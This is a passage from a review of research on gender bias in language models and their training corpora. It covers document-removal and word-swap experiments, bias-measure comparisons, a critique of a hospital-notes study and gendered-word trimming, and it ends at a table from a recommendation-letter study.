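One corpus can also be a poor substitute for another. *SPAGBias* retrieved 100,000 documents for each of 62 types of place from C4, a widely used web corpus. After correcting for the overall frequency of gendered words, it found that words for women appear disproportionately with private places, such as rooms in a home. Only one of six models, Phi-3, clearly associated women with private places as a group. The models agreed better about individual places, such as by associating women with kitchens and men with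 garages. C4 was not the full training text of these models, so the mismatch could be due to the missing text or to later training. The study describes its results as trends and makes no causal claim.

Developers of commercial models seldom disclose their training data. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared how diseases are associated with race and gender in online text to the biases that earlier research had found in GPT-4. A resemblance is consistent with GPT-4 having learned from similar text, but it can't show which text influenced the model.

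The same text may also affect different models differently. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) examined how models' tendency to prescribe opioids changed with the patient's demographics. The models had several architectures and were trained on either a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens or general web text. The patterns differed between corpora and between architectures, often unpredictably. These results concern ethnicity and age more than gender, but they suggest that one can't reliably infer a model's bias from its corpus alone.

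Comparing versions of the same model shows more reliably when a change happened. If two successive versions of OLMo receive the same prompts and the later one writes about many more women, the training between them caused the change. The cause could be the gender balance of the new examples, the kind of answer favoured in the preference pairs, or a general change in style that happens to produce more female characters. Counting words in the new examples tests only the first explanation, and even if the counts matched the model's output perfectly, the model might have changed without those examples.

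## Experiments that vary the training and measure the model again

Researchers can test whether a text causes a model's bias by altering the text, training the model again and checking whether its bias score changes. They can also keep the text the same and change the model, which shows how much of the score has other causes. Pretraining a large model costs too much for most research groups, so these experiments mostly use small models, short stretches of pretraining, or further training of a finished model.

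### Removing documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced an embedding's bias score to individual documents. They define a document's contribution as

contribution = score with the full corpus − score without the document.

Measuring each document's effect directly would mean retraining once for every document, so Brunet and colleagues found a shortcut for GloVe. GloVe learns from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together. The table for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so they can remove one document by subtracting its counts. They then use influence functions, which rely on the slope and curvature of the training loss, to estimate how far each test word's embedding would move. To keep the calculation fast, they treat the context vectors as fixed.

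Researchers used a method that estimates how removing articles from the training text would change a model's score on a bias test. They applied it to 20 years of *New York Times* articles, using a WEAT test that compares science and arts words with male and female words. The effect size was 1.14, which means that science words were more strongly associated with male words than arts words were. To check the method, they removed sets of articles, retrained the model, and found that the actual changes matched the estimates almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985). Across two corpora and two WEAT tests, 38 of 40 sets chosen by the method changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets, which is about the number expected by chance.

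Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the score. Most of the influential articles affected the score as one would expect. For example, obituaries of male scientists raised it, and a report on the obstacles facing women in astronomy lowered it. But many contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their groups, and a few articles can change a rare word's embedding a lot. So the reversal is evidence that text controls the score, but also that WEAT can depend heavily on a tiny part of a corpus.

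In the same study, Brunet and colleagues compared a corpus-level measure with a model-level one. They ran WEAT on the embeddings and on a table of PMI values from the *Times*, with negative values set to zero. The comparison is unusually fair because both scores used the same text and formula. Across 2,000 random sets of words, the scores correlated at about 0.85.

The PMI table was much worse than influence functions at identifying which documents mattered. In a corpus of Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents it ranked as most responsible lowered the embeddings' score by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten chosen by influence functions. One likely reason is that some of the most influential *Times* articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. A direct count misses synonyms, but they still affect the embeddings because they appear near the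 same words as the test words do.

Removing the 10,000 *Times* articles that contributed most to GloVe's score, less than 1% of the total, also lowered word2vec's score from 1.35 to 0.11, so the effect isn't specific to GloVe. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) later extended this kind of tracing to deeper networks.

### Swapping gendered words

Another approach keeps every document but swaps its gendered words. For *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models of that name, researchers swapped gendered pronouns in the last 7% of the pretraining text and repeated that part of the training, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the data. Measured bias fell at every model size. It fell most in the larger models, though these were also more biased to begin with.

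In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change early in the pretraining of two OLMo 2 models. They gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked whom the pronoun referred to. They picked professions for which the model answered correctly when the pronoun matched the gender stereotype but incorrectly when it didn't. In training documents that mentioned those professions, they changed every stereotyped pronoun to the opposite gender. This affected 4.5% to 12.1% of documents but less than 1% of tokens.

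The accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models, for both male and female professions, but it didn't close. The models had already learned from earlier text, and a pronoun in the same document as "developer" may refer to someone else. Repeating exactly the same stretch of training gave different results, so the researchers ran each condition three times and compared the results with reruns on the original text to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of the pronouns.

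Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, balanced the text from the start. For each Wikipedia sentence with a word from a list of gendered pairs, they added a copy with the word swapped, so "the man who pioneered the church" also appeared as "the woman who pioneered the church". They then trained BERT Large from scratch:

| Measure | Original BERT Large | Trained with swapped copies |
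|---|---|---|
| Gendered completions, using nouns such as "the poetess" | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gendered completions, using first names | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Pronoun resolution | 0.37 | 0.25 |

For the first two rows, the model fills in templates such as "Maria studied ___ at college". The score is the average number of completions per template that it gives significantly more often for one gender. For the other two rows, the model is first trained further on a task. The score is the correlation between how strongly the model links each occupation with women and the share of women in that occupation in the US workforce.

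Swapping gendered words in the training text nearly eliminated the difference for gendered nouns but hardly affected first names. Names weren't on the list of words to swap, so "Maria" still appeared in the same contexts as before. The remaining correlation in pronoun resolution may come from the task's own training text, which the researchers had not balanced.

In a separate test, Webster and colleagues replaced names beginning with A to M with names of a random gender. The score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2, and the score for names beginning with N to Z fell slightly, from 2.5 to 2.0. But replacing the A to M names with others of the same gender also lowered their score, to 2.5, so some of the improvement came from replacing the names rather than from changing their gender.

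### Rebalancing and filtering a small corpus

Adding swapped copies also makes a corpus larger and more repetitive, which could itself affect a model. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested this with a small BERT-like model and a corpus of about 100 million words. The model trains in about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so they could run proper controls. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each gendered sentence made the corpus 59% larger and clearly reduced bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced it only a little, so most of the improvement came from balancing the genders.

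Trhlik and colleagues also tested whether toxic text causes bias by deleting the 3.39% of sentences that automatic classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful. Bias fell significantly, and deleting an equal number of other sentences did not have the same effect. They conclude that toxicity itself drives bias. But when they had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences to remove the toxicity and keep the meaning, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced its own biases. It is also possible that toxic sentences mention women and minorities unusually often, and deleting them reduced bias partly by removing those mentions. A better control would delete non-toxic sentences that mention the same groups.

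The bias score averages StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which cover subjects such as race and religion as well as gender, so the effect of toxic text on gender bias alone could be larger or smaller.

### Setting the proportion of male sentences

If researchers set the gender balance of the training text themselves, they can check which bias scores detect it. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, collected sentences with only male or only female words from news and from books. They fine-tuned BERT and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on 11 mixtures ranging from entirely female to entirely male. Then they calculated how well five bias scores correlated with the male share:

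| Score | BERT, news | BERT, books | ALBERT, news | ALBERT, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability bias score | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| StereoSet score | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| All unmasked likelihood (AUL) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| AUL with attention weights | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

AUL compares pairs of sentences, as CrowS-Pairs does, but gives the model every word instead of hiding some. The last version gives more weight to words that the model's attention mechanism emphasizes. These correlations are all rather weak. With 11 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

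Fine-tuning clearly changed the models. For neutral occupations such as "writer", the original BERT gave "he" a probability of 0.48 and "she" 0.28. After fine-tuning on an even mixture of male and female text, both probabilities were close to 0.5, and they moved in the expected directions as the mixture changed. This is roughly what the loss argument predicts, though the models exaggerated the imbalance when the mixture was below 20% or above 80% male.

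Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the log probability score is inaccurate because it follows the mixture poorly. That seems too harsh, because the score corrects for any general preference for one gender, which is mostly what this experiment creates.

A similar objection applies to the scores based on stereotypes. If a model always prefers the sentence about a man, it will choose the stereotyped version when the stereotype is about men and the other version when it is about women. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds of stereotype, the model scores 50%, the same as an unbiased model. So the experiment is a good test of whether a score detects representation bias, but a poor test of whether it detects stereotyping. To test for stereotyping, one would need to vary associations, such as how often "nurse" appears with "she", while keeping the overall gender balance fixed.

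### Judging a corpus by a model trained on it

Some researchers use a model's score to measure the bias of a corpus. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora*, Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately on ten labelled datasets and measured how strongly the embeddings of 320 profession words aligned with a gender direction, toward either the male or the female end. BERT scored 0.0509 before fine-tuning. The score rose to 0.0628 after fine-tuning on toxic comments, 0.0963 on sentences labelled for grammar, and 0.1271 on RtGender, a collection of replies to online posts.

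One study trained BERT further on different texts and concluded that innocuous-looking text can be more biased than toxic text. But the model's bias score after this training combines the bias of the new text with the bias that BERT already had, and it also depends on the task and the amount of training. For example, the task in RtGender is to predict the gender of the person being replied to. This trains the model to represent gender more strongly, even if the replies contain few stereotypes about professions.

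Fine-tuning on the smallest dataset, which has 636 lines, raised the model's bias score by nearly half, to 0.0753. The fine-tuned model did its task with only 52% accuracy, about as well as guessing. Fine-tuning on a dataset of 104,744 lines raised the score only to 0.0519. Fine-tuning can apparently change this score a good deal even when the model learns little about the task, so the score shouldn't be read as a property of the text. Counting words in each dataset, or fine-tuning on the same text with shuffled labels, would help separate the causes.

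### Following one model through training

The relationship between text and model also changes as training progresses. Van der Wal and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, for 40 passes through their Wikipedia text. At many points they measured how far its embeddings of 54 occupations leaned towards female or male. They distinguish three phases:

| Phase | How the embeddings represent gender | What correlates with occupation bias |
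|---|---|---|
| Formation (first 30% of the first pass) | The main gender dimension keeps changing | Mainly how often the word occurs |
| Consolidation (until about the third pass) | The model settles on one dimension and reorganises around it | Word count matters less, and the correlation with US labour statistics rises to about 0.4 |
| Specialisation (remaining passes) | Gender becomes more concentrated in that dimension | The correlation with labour statistics stays at about 0.4 |

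Word count probably matters early because training has barely moved the embeddings of rare words from their random starting values. During the first pass through the training data, the difference between female and male PMI becomes a better predictor of bias than either PMI alone. The correlation between bias and labour statistics grows fastest at about the same time. The model was not trained on those statistics, so it must have learned the pattern from the text.

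PMI doesn't seem to capture all of that pattern. In the Wikipedia text, the PMI difference correlated with the labour statistics at only 0.33, slightly less than the embeddings did. But with 54 occupations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.33 runs from about 0.07 to 0.55, so the embeddings may not match the labour statistics any better than PMI does.

Van der Wal and colleagues also tested whether bias in the embeddings carries over to whole sentences. They compared the model's representation of "A janitor is playing the guitar" with its representations of the same sentence about a man and about a woman, and repeated this with 276 templates. By the end of training, an occupation's bias in this task correlated at 0.6 with its bias in the embeddings. They call the task "downstream", but they did not train a classifier for it, so the correlation shows moderate agreement between two measures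 of the language model itself.

The main gender dimension in the embeddings mostly separated female words from all others, while information about male words was spread over the remaining dimensions. When the researchers removed the strongest gender direction from the embeddings, the average female bias of occupations fell sharply but the male bias rose. In the similarity task, the male bias fell more than the female bias, which they couldn't explain. Removing three directions in succession reduced bias in the similarity task with little damage to the model's word predictions. So the embeddings influence how the model treats sentences, but a partial correction can reduce bias for one gender and not the other.

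### The same text with a different model

Comparing different sizes of a model is a rough test of whether the training text alone determines the bias score, because developers usually train all sizes on the same text. Webster and colleagues found that ALBERT Base and ALBERT Large were equally good at pronoun resolution, with an F-score of 0.92. But their bias scores, measured as a correlation with the share of women in each occupation, were 0.28 for Base and 0.50 for Large. Across four sizes of BERT, the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with no consistent trend.

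Training settings that seem unrelated to gender also affect measured bias. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from relying too much on any one connection. Webster and colleagues trained BERT Large further on ordinary Wikipedia text with more dropout. The pronoun correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.10, and the number of gendered completions for names fell from 3.4 to 0.7. The F-score for pronoun resolution also fell, from 0.93 to 0.88. These figures may overstate the effect of dropout, because the researchers tried several settings and reported the one with the least bias, and the original model had no extra training.

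Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, found that larger models in the RoBERTa and T5 families had higher log probability bias scores. But when they tested these families and DeBERTa on sentences such as "The engineer informed the client that she would need more time", larger models were less likely to change their answer when the pronoun's gender changed.

The errors that remained were more often stereotyped. In DeBERTa, stereotyped errors rose from 17% of all errors in the smallest model to 41% in the largest. Their number may not have risen, however. If a small model makes 100 errors and a large one makes 40, those shares give 17 and about 16 stereotyped errors. Whether the larger model is more biased depends on whether one cares about the number of people it misjudges or the pattern of its mistakes.

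*Seq vs Seq* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by training pairs of models on the same data. One model in each pair learned to fill in hidden words, as BERT does, and the other learned to predict the next word. The BERT-like models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often, though both kinds showed a strong male bias. Part of the difference may come from the test, because the BERT-like models filled in a blank while the next-word models scored complete sentences.

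### How far the corpus determines the score

Changing the gendered words in training text can change a model's bias, and the controls rule out repetition or random variation as the main explanation. But a model does not simply copy the gender balance of each word in its training text. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation systems, which must often choose between masculine and feminine forms. The training data and the systems both leaned masculine overall, but none of the systems closely followed the data's balance for individual terms.

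A corpus count is therefore better at predicting which way a model's bias will move when the text changes than at predicting the model's score. The correlation of 0.85 in the *Times* experiment is probably close to a best case, because both measures used the same text, words and formula. Changing the model size, dropout setting or training objective can change the score substantially even if the text stays the same.

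## Comparing the two measures word by word in hospital notes

Minot and colleagues scored the words in hospital notes with both a corpus-level and a model-level measure, then looked for the words whose scores disagreed most. The disagreements were often extreme. For example, the drug name "flomax" was the 11th most gendered word in one set of notes but only the 10,891st in BERT's embeddings. Some of these gaps reflect real differences between hospital notes and general text, but others come from the way the researchers extracted scores from BERT.

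The study first appeared in 2021, and a revised version followed in 2022 in *ACM Transactions on Computing for Healthcare*. It also forms a chapter of Minot's doctoral dissertation, *Gauge against the machine* (2022). The revision explains some results more fully, but the word ranks used here are the same in both versions.

### The notes

The larger set of notes comes from MIMIC-III, a database of patients in intensive care at one Boston hospital. It covers adults treated between 2001 and 2012 and newborns treated between 2001 and 2008 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The adults' median age was 65.8, and 55.9% were male. Software removed names, addresses and other identifying details from the notes, so first names should rarely reveal a patient's gender.

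Minot and colleagues used only discharge summaries, nursing notes and physicians' notes for patients with at least three documents. They deleted numbers and dates, partly because some numbers, such as a high body weight, could suggest that the patient was a man. About 43% of the remaining words were in notes about women.

The second set, n2c2, is much smaller. It has 1,304 records for 296 patients and about 805,000 words, according to *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*. The patients came from three groups of people with diabetes, according to *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts*. Competition organisers released the notes to test software that finds and removes identifying details, so the notes still contain names. The notes had no gender labels, and Minot and colleagues added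 their own.

### Three rankings

The first ranking uses only the notes. Minot and colleagues used rank-turbulence divergence (RTD) to compare how words rank by frequency in notes about women and notes about men. "Wife" came first in the RTD ranking for MIMIC-III. It was roughly the 245th most common word in notes about men and the 5,545th in notes about women. Pronouns contribute more to the divergence when they are included, so this ranking apparently leaves them out.

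The second ranking uses BERT. The researchers chose nine female words, such as "she", "woman" and "lady", and nine male ones, and averaged the embeddings in each group. They then entered every word from the notes into BERT by itself and calculated its cosine similarity to each average. This produced two lists, one ranking the words by similarity to the female average and the other by similarity to the male average. A word is highly gendered in BERT if its positions on the two lists differ greatly, as measured by RTD.

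Finally, they applied RTD to the two gender rankings themselves, a method they call divergence-of-divergence or RTD². A word scores highly if it is near the top of one ranking and far down the other. These are some of the results for MIMIC-III, with half ranks rounded up:

| Word | Gender rank in BERT | Gender rank in the notes | Frequency rank, notes about women | Frequency rank, notes about men |
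|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 6,288 | 3 | 251 | 1,719 |
| m | 244 | 2 | 2,103 | 249 |
| husband | 860 | 4 | 495 | 5,114 |
| grandmother | 4 | 3,517 | 6,090 | 7,643 |
| cervical | 7 | 18,374 | 1,554 | 1,552 |
| flomax | 10,891 | 11 | 17,521 | 4,096 |
| hypothyroidism | 17,831 | 12 | 1,240 | 2,920 |
| biggest | 3 | 7,595 | 17,521 | 21,173 |

These figures come from the study's full table. The study's text ranks "m" 7th in the notes and "grandmother" 3,571st, but 7 is the position of "m" on the list of disagreements, and 3,571 looks like a misprint.

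A word's original ranks are more informative than its position on the list of disagreements. "Daughter" (1st in BERT and 16th in the notes) and "wife" (13th and 1st) are among the top 50 disagreements even though both measures rank them as highly gendered, because RTD gives a lot of weight to differences near the top of a ranking. The published order of the list also doesn't quite follow from the ranks. "Ovarian" (16,374th and 8th) should come above "teenage" (9th and 5,513th) at any setting of α, but "ovarian" is 24th on the list and "teenage" is 10th.

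### Four kinds of disagreement

The letters "f" and "m" are highly gendered in the notes because doctors use them to record a patient's sex. In general text, a single letter can also be an initial, a unit or part of a formula, so it is unsurprising that BERT ranks them lower. The lower ranks still show that a general model's embeddings can reflect a convention of medical writing very poorly.

The two measures differ on family words for another reason. The embedding score is supposed to reflect the gender associated with a word, while the count reflects the gender of the patient whose notes contain it. "Grandmother" always refers to a woman, but patients of either gender have grandmothers, so the word is a weak clue to the patient's gender. "Husband" is a much stronger clue, because it usually refers to the patient's spouse and most patients with husbands are women. "Daughter" is more common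 in notes about women, apparently because daughters more often provide information about their mothers, as Minot explains.

RTD² also misses some disagreements, because it compares how strongly gendered a word is, not which gender it leans toward. "Wife" ranks highly on both measures. In the notes it signals that the patient is a man, but in BERT it may well lean female, since a wife is a woman. If so, the two measures link it to opposite genders.

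The gender differences in medical words mostly reflect which illnesses men and women have. Flomax is a drug for men with an enlarged prostate, and all 1,490 patients in the database with the most common code for that condition are male. Doctors diagnosed hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, in 3,307 women (about 16% of female patients) and 1,610 men (about 6% of male patients), so "hypothyroidism" could rank higher in notes about women even if doctors wrote without bias.

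Conversely, "cervical" ranks 7th in BERT but is almost equally common in notes about women and men. It can refer to the cervix or the neck, and Minot and colleagues think this explains the disagreement. A count of single words combines the two meanings. Counting phrases such as "cervical cancer" and "cervical spine" separately would show whether only one meaning is strongly gendered.

### Conversational and medical words

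Minot and colleagues also measured each word's overall similarity to the gendered words by taking the higher of its two cosines. The 163,539 distinct words from MIMIC-III formed two clusters, around 0.87 and 0.6. Random samples from the higher cluster included "boring", "progress" and "social", while those from the lower one included "perioperatively" and "transfuse". The researchers describe the clusters as roughly conversational and medical. The medical cluster has more distinct words, but the conversational words occur far more often.

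The researchers suggest that this separation helps explain why removing gendered words from the notes loses little medical information. But the clusters may partly result from how BERT processes words. BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 words and word pieces, so it must split most of the 163,539 words into several pieces, whose embeddings the researchers averaged. The gendered words they chose are all common enough to have single embeddings, and an averaged embedding may be less similar to those regardless of what the word means. The samples from the lower cluster also included "suptitration" and "flutter/occasional", which look more like typing errors than medical terms. Comparing only medical and conversational words that BERT doesn't split would help distinguish between the two explanations.

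The clusters also affect the gender ranking. A word that resembles neither group will be far down both similarity lists, where RTD gives less weight to differences in rank. Suppose a conversational word is 10th on one list and 15th on the other, while a medical word is 10,000th and 15,000th. At α = 1/3, the setting used for the notes, the first word contributes 0.48 and the second only 0.08, although their ranks differ by the same factor. This reduces the contribution of medical words such as "flomax", whichever gender they are closer to.

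### Problems with the BERT ranking

Some of the BERT ranks are hard to believe. In MIMIC-III, the five words BERT ranks as most gendered are "daughter", "sexually", "biggest", "grandmother" and "infected". It is unclear why "biggest" should rank above "wife", and Minot and colleagues don't discuss it. For a conversational word, a tiny difference between two high cosines may produce a large RTD score.

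The n2c2 results reveal a more basic problem. These are the ranks for three titles, with and without a full stop:

| Word | Gender rank in BERT | Gender rank in the n2c2 notes |
|---|---|---|
| mr | 5 | 437 |
| mr. | 15,307 | 6 |
| mrs | 1 | 1,173 |
| mrs. | 2,860 | 16 |
| ms | 4 | 6,561 |
| ms. | 2,208 | 11 |

These six entries are all among the 16 largest disagreements between BERT and the n2c2 notes, but "mr" and "mr." mean the same thing. BERT treats the full stop as a separate token, so the score for "mr." averages the title and the punctuation. The notes favour the versions with full stops because doctors usually write them that way. Removing punctuation before making either ranking would probably eliminate these disagreements.

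The rank of "male" is even clearer evidence that this score does not reliably identify gendered words. "Male" is one of the nine words in the male group, yet its gender rank in BERT is 21,798th out of roughly 27,000 words in n2c2. This may be because people use "male" and "female" in very similar sentences, so their embeddings may be close to each other and to both groups.

The choice of words for each group may also affect the ranks. The female group contains two titles, "Ms" and "Mrs", while the male group contains only "Mr", with "him" in place of a second title. A word that resembles titles in general could therefore appear slightly female. Minot and colleagues didn't report how the ranks would change with different word groups.

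They also didn't give BERT any context for the words. They tried putting words into template sentences but found that the embeddings changed too little to justify the extra step. This is consistent with Delobelle and colleagues' finding that scores based on a word's own embedding were fairly stable across templates. But stable scores can still be wrong, and a template such as "This is cervical" wouldn't show which meaning a doctor intended, whereas the sentences from the notes would.

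### Whether a model trained on the notes agrees better

BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, not on these notes, so the comparison changes both the text and the measure. A low BERT rank for "hypothyroidism" could mean that the word is less gendered in BERT's training text, that BERT failed to learn an association present there, or that BERT learned the association but the cosine score didn't detect it.

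Minot and colleagues also published the same comparison with Clinical BERT, the version trained further on MIMIC-III notes, which they consider more suitable in practice:

| Word | Gender rank in BERT | Gender rank in Clinical BERT | Gender rank in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| wife | 13 | 3,588 | 1 |
| m | 244 | 7,181 | 2 |
| f | 6,288 | 2,166 | 3 |
| husband | 860 | 2,958 | 4 |
| flomax | 10,891 | 14,782 | 11 |
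| hypothyroidism | 17,831 | 17,820 | 12 |

If the difference in text were the main problem, these words should rank higher in Clinical BERT than in BERT. Only "f" clearly does, while "wife", "husband", "m" and "flomax" rank lower. But this is weak evidence that the notes and a model trained on them disagree, because the three most gendered words in Clinical BERT are, in order, "is", "yells" and "looking". The word "is" ranks 24th by frequency both in notes about women and in notes about men.

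Minot and colleagues say the Clinical BERT scores are of limited use because it is hard to build gendered word groups from technical language. That could be part of the problem, but the trouble with "male" and "mr." suggests that the scoring method would need fixing even with better word groups. Clinical BERT also started from a model trained on other text, so its embeddings don't reflect the notes alone.

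### What a fairer test would probably find

A fairer test would use a model trained mainly on the notes and embed each word in the sentences where doctors used it. It would also record whether each word leans female or male, and check that obvious words such as "male" get sensible scores. Counting words in BERT's own training text would also show whether "hypothyroidism" is gendered there.

The disagreements over "mr." and "biggest" would probably disappear, because they seem to come from punctuation and tiny differences in cosine. The disagreement over "cervical" would probably shrink if both measures distinguished the neck from the cervix. The measures should also agree better on "f" and "m", since a model can learn that "she" is likely to follow "f" in a description of a patient.

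"Flomax" would probably become much more gendered in the model, because nearly all the patients who take it are men and the notes should often mention it near "he". The change for "hypothyroidism" is less certain, because a third of the patients with that diagnosis are men and a model can predict most of the words around it without knowing the patient's gender. The measures could still differ somewhat even if the model had learned the notes well.

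Most of the disagreement over "grandmother" should remain however good the model is, because the two measures count different things. The word refers to a woman but is a poor guide to the patient's gender. The measures could also keep disagreeing about "husband" for the same reason. A count of notes by patient classes it as female, while an embedding could place it near words for men. To make the measures comparable, one would have to use the model to predict the patient's gender from the sentence containing "husband", instead of measuring how close the word is to "he" or "she".

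Minot and colleagues conclude that their counts identify bias in the notes more effectively than scores from language models do. This is reasonable practical advice for finding words that reveal a patient's gender. Anyone relying on the BERT ranking would have missed "flomax" and "hypothyroidism", whether because of BERT's training text or the scoring method. But the comparison doesn't show that word counts are better than model-level measures in general, since they tested only one such measure, and it ranked "male" as less gendered than most other words in the notes.

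## Removing gendered words from the text

If a small set of words reveals most patients' gender, a developer can delete those words from the notes before training a classifier, which is called trimming. Minot and colleagues found that deleting 268 words from the MIMIC-III notes made gender hard to predict and barely affected most diagnoses. But studies of letters and résumés show that some gender signal usually remains, and hiding gender doesn't necessarily make a classifier's errors more equal.

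### Trimming the hospital notes

Minot and colleagues ranked the words by how much each contributed to the divergence (RTD) between notes about women and notes about men. Starting with the largest contributor, they deleted words from all the notes until the deleted words accounted for a chosen share of the total divergence, such as 10%. For example, if five words contribute 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, a target of 40% deletes only the first word, and a target of 70% deletes the first two.

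In MIMIC-III, the first 10% required removing 268 words, about 0.16% of the distinct words in the notes. Each further step requires removing many more, because words lower on the list contribute less. The notes kept roughly their usual lengths up to 30%, but heavier trimming shortened many of them drastically.

The researchers trained and tested Clinical BERT classifiers on notes trimmed to different levels:

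| Divergence removed | Matthews coefficient for gender | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.9 | 0.23 to 0.67 |
| 10% | About 0.2 | Mostly unchanged |
| About 80% | About 0 | Six of the ten begin to get noticeably worse |

If women and men were equally numerous and equally easy to classify, a coefficient of 0.2 would mean classifying 60% of patients correctly. Further trimming between 10% and nearly 80% did little to hide gender, so a developer has little reason to go beyond the first step.

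The diagnosis classifiers still performed well after the first 268 words were removed, even though some of those words are medical. "Coronary" is among the 20 most gendered words in the notes, yet the classifier for coronary atherosclerosis kept some predictive power even when the most words were removed. Hospital notes are repetitive, and a patient's drugs, tests and operations can reveal a diagnosis without its name.

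Urinary tract infection was the exception, with a classifier that started at only 0.23 and ended with no predictive power. Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences in how the infection presents may explain this. The classifier may also have relied largely on gender, since this was the only one of the ten conditions with more female than male patients (61%). Suppose half the patients in a test set have the infection, and 43% of the others are women. A program that labeled every woman as infected and every man as uninfected would score about 0.18, not far below 0.23.

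In this case, trimming may have removed useful medical information. *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias* reports that removing gender information from word embeddings also made clinical predictions worse, and attributes this to the clinical value of that information.

Minot and colleagues also trained simpler classifiers, based on word counts, for 123 conditions. Removing half the divergence had relatively little effect on most of them. The loss in performance seemed unrelated to the share of women among a condition's patients, but the evidence is unclear because the study reports an R² of −2.48, which is impossible for an ordinary straight line fitted to the same points.

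### Weaknesses in the design

The researchers chose the words using the whole corpus, before splitting it into training and test sets. A test set is supposed to represent patients the developer has never seen, but the genders of the test patients had already influenced the word list. Suppose a rare word occurs in only two notes, both about women in the test set. The word could be on a list made from the whole corpus but not on one made from the training notes alone. Removing it would take away a clue that the gender classifier might have on new patients.

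This probably matters little for the first 268 words, since MIMIC-III is large and RTD at this setting gives more weight to fairly common words. It matters more for heavy trimming, which also removes rare words. Making the list from the training patients alone would avoid the problem.

Trimming also changes which part of a note the classifier uses. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and many notes are longer. If the classifier uses only the beginning of a note, deleting words there makes room for later text. That text could add information about a diagnosis and offset some of what trimming removes. Trimming would then reduce the classifier's performance less than it would for a model that uses the whole note.

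The experiment doesn't show that trimming reduces the error gap. A classifier that can't distinguish women from men may still miss a larger share of ill women than of ill men.

### A list chosen by hand

In the smaller n2c2 collection, Minot and colleagues instead deleted a short list of obviously gendered words. The study counts 20 words in its text and prints 18 in a table, including "she", "he", "lady" and "gentleman". These are the Matthews coefficients for predicting gender, where a pass is one run through the training notes:

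| Notes and training | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| All words, one pass | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Listed words deleted, one pass | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Listed words deleted, ten passes | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The words left after the deletion still contained plenty of clues to gender. BERT recovered most of its original score after ten training passes, although after one pass the deletion had seemed to hide gender completely.

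One pass was probably too little training. The collection has 1,304 records, and the model is updated once for every 48 of them, so one pass gives at most 27 updates. That was evidently enough to learn from "she" and "he" but not from subtler words. An undertrained classifier can therefore score near zero even when the text still contains signs of gender. This is less likely with MIMIC-III, which has far more notes to train on.

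The n2c2 notes also contain other clues to gender, such as names. The title "mr." may remain too, since deleting "Mr" may have missed it. The records come from only 296 patients, so if one patient's records fell into both the training and test sets, the classifier could learn to recognise that patient.

For these reasons, comparing 0.88 in n2c2 with 0.2 in MIMIC-III doesn't prove that trimming works better than a hand-picked list. A fair test would delete each list's words from the same notes and train the classifiers for the same length of time. Trimming would probably still work better, because the hand-picked list leaves in "husband", "wife" and "prostate".

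### Choosing words from a corpus or from a model

A classifier trained to predict gender can also identify the words to delete. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with word counts from the text. They used 8,992 letters recommending applicants to an American training programme for anaesthetists, 2,787 about women and 6,205 about men.

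They first replaced names with placeholders and male words with their female counterparts, so "he" became "she" in every letter. They preferred this to using "they" because it kept the sentences grammatical. But the replacements may still leave clues to the person's gender. If writers call men "gentlemen" more often than they call women "ladies", a letter containing "lady" after the replacement is more likely to be about a man.

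Their corpus method was TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies a word's frequency in a document by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents. The researchers merged all the letters about women into one document and all those about men into another, then compared each word's two scores. With only two documents, every word found in both gets the same factor, so the method mostly compares frequencies.

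These were the ten words of each type with the largest differences:

| | Higher in letters about women | Higher in letters about men |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | identifi, outstanding, clinical, pediatric, public, global, identifier, numerous, new, social | calm, young, medical, good, professional, ethic, long, internal, appropriate, respectful |
| Verbs | take, complete, stand, support, organize, present, excel, match, care, recruit | show, like, feel, believe, learn, display, know, spend, supervise, build |
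| Nouns | health, research, identifier, student, applicant, surgery, education, community, leadership, patient | medicine, staff, knowledge, physician, practice, time, anesthesia, year, number, rotation |

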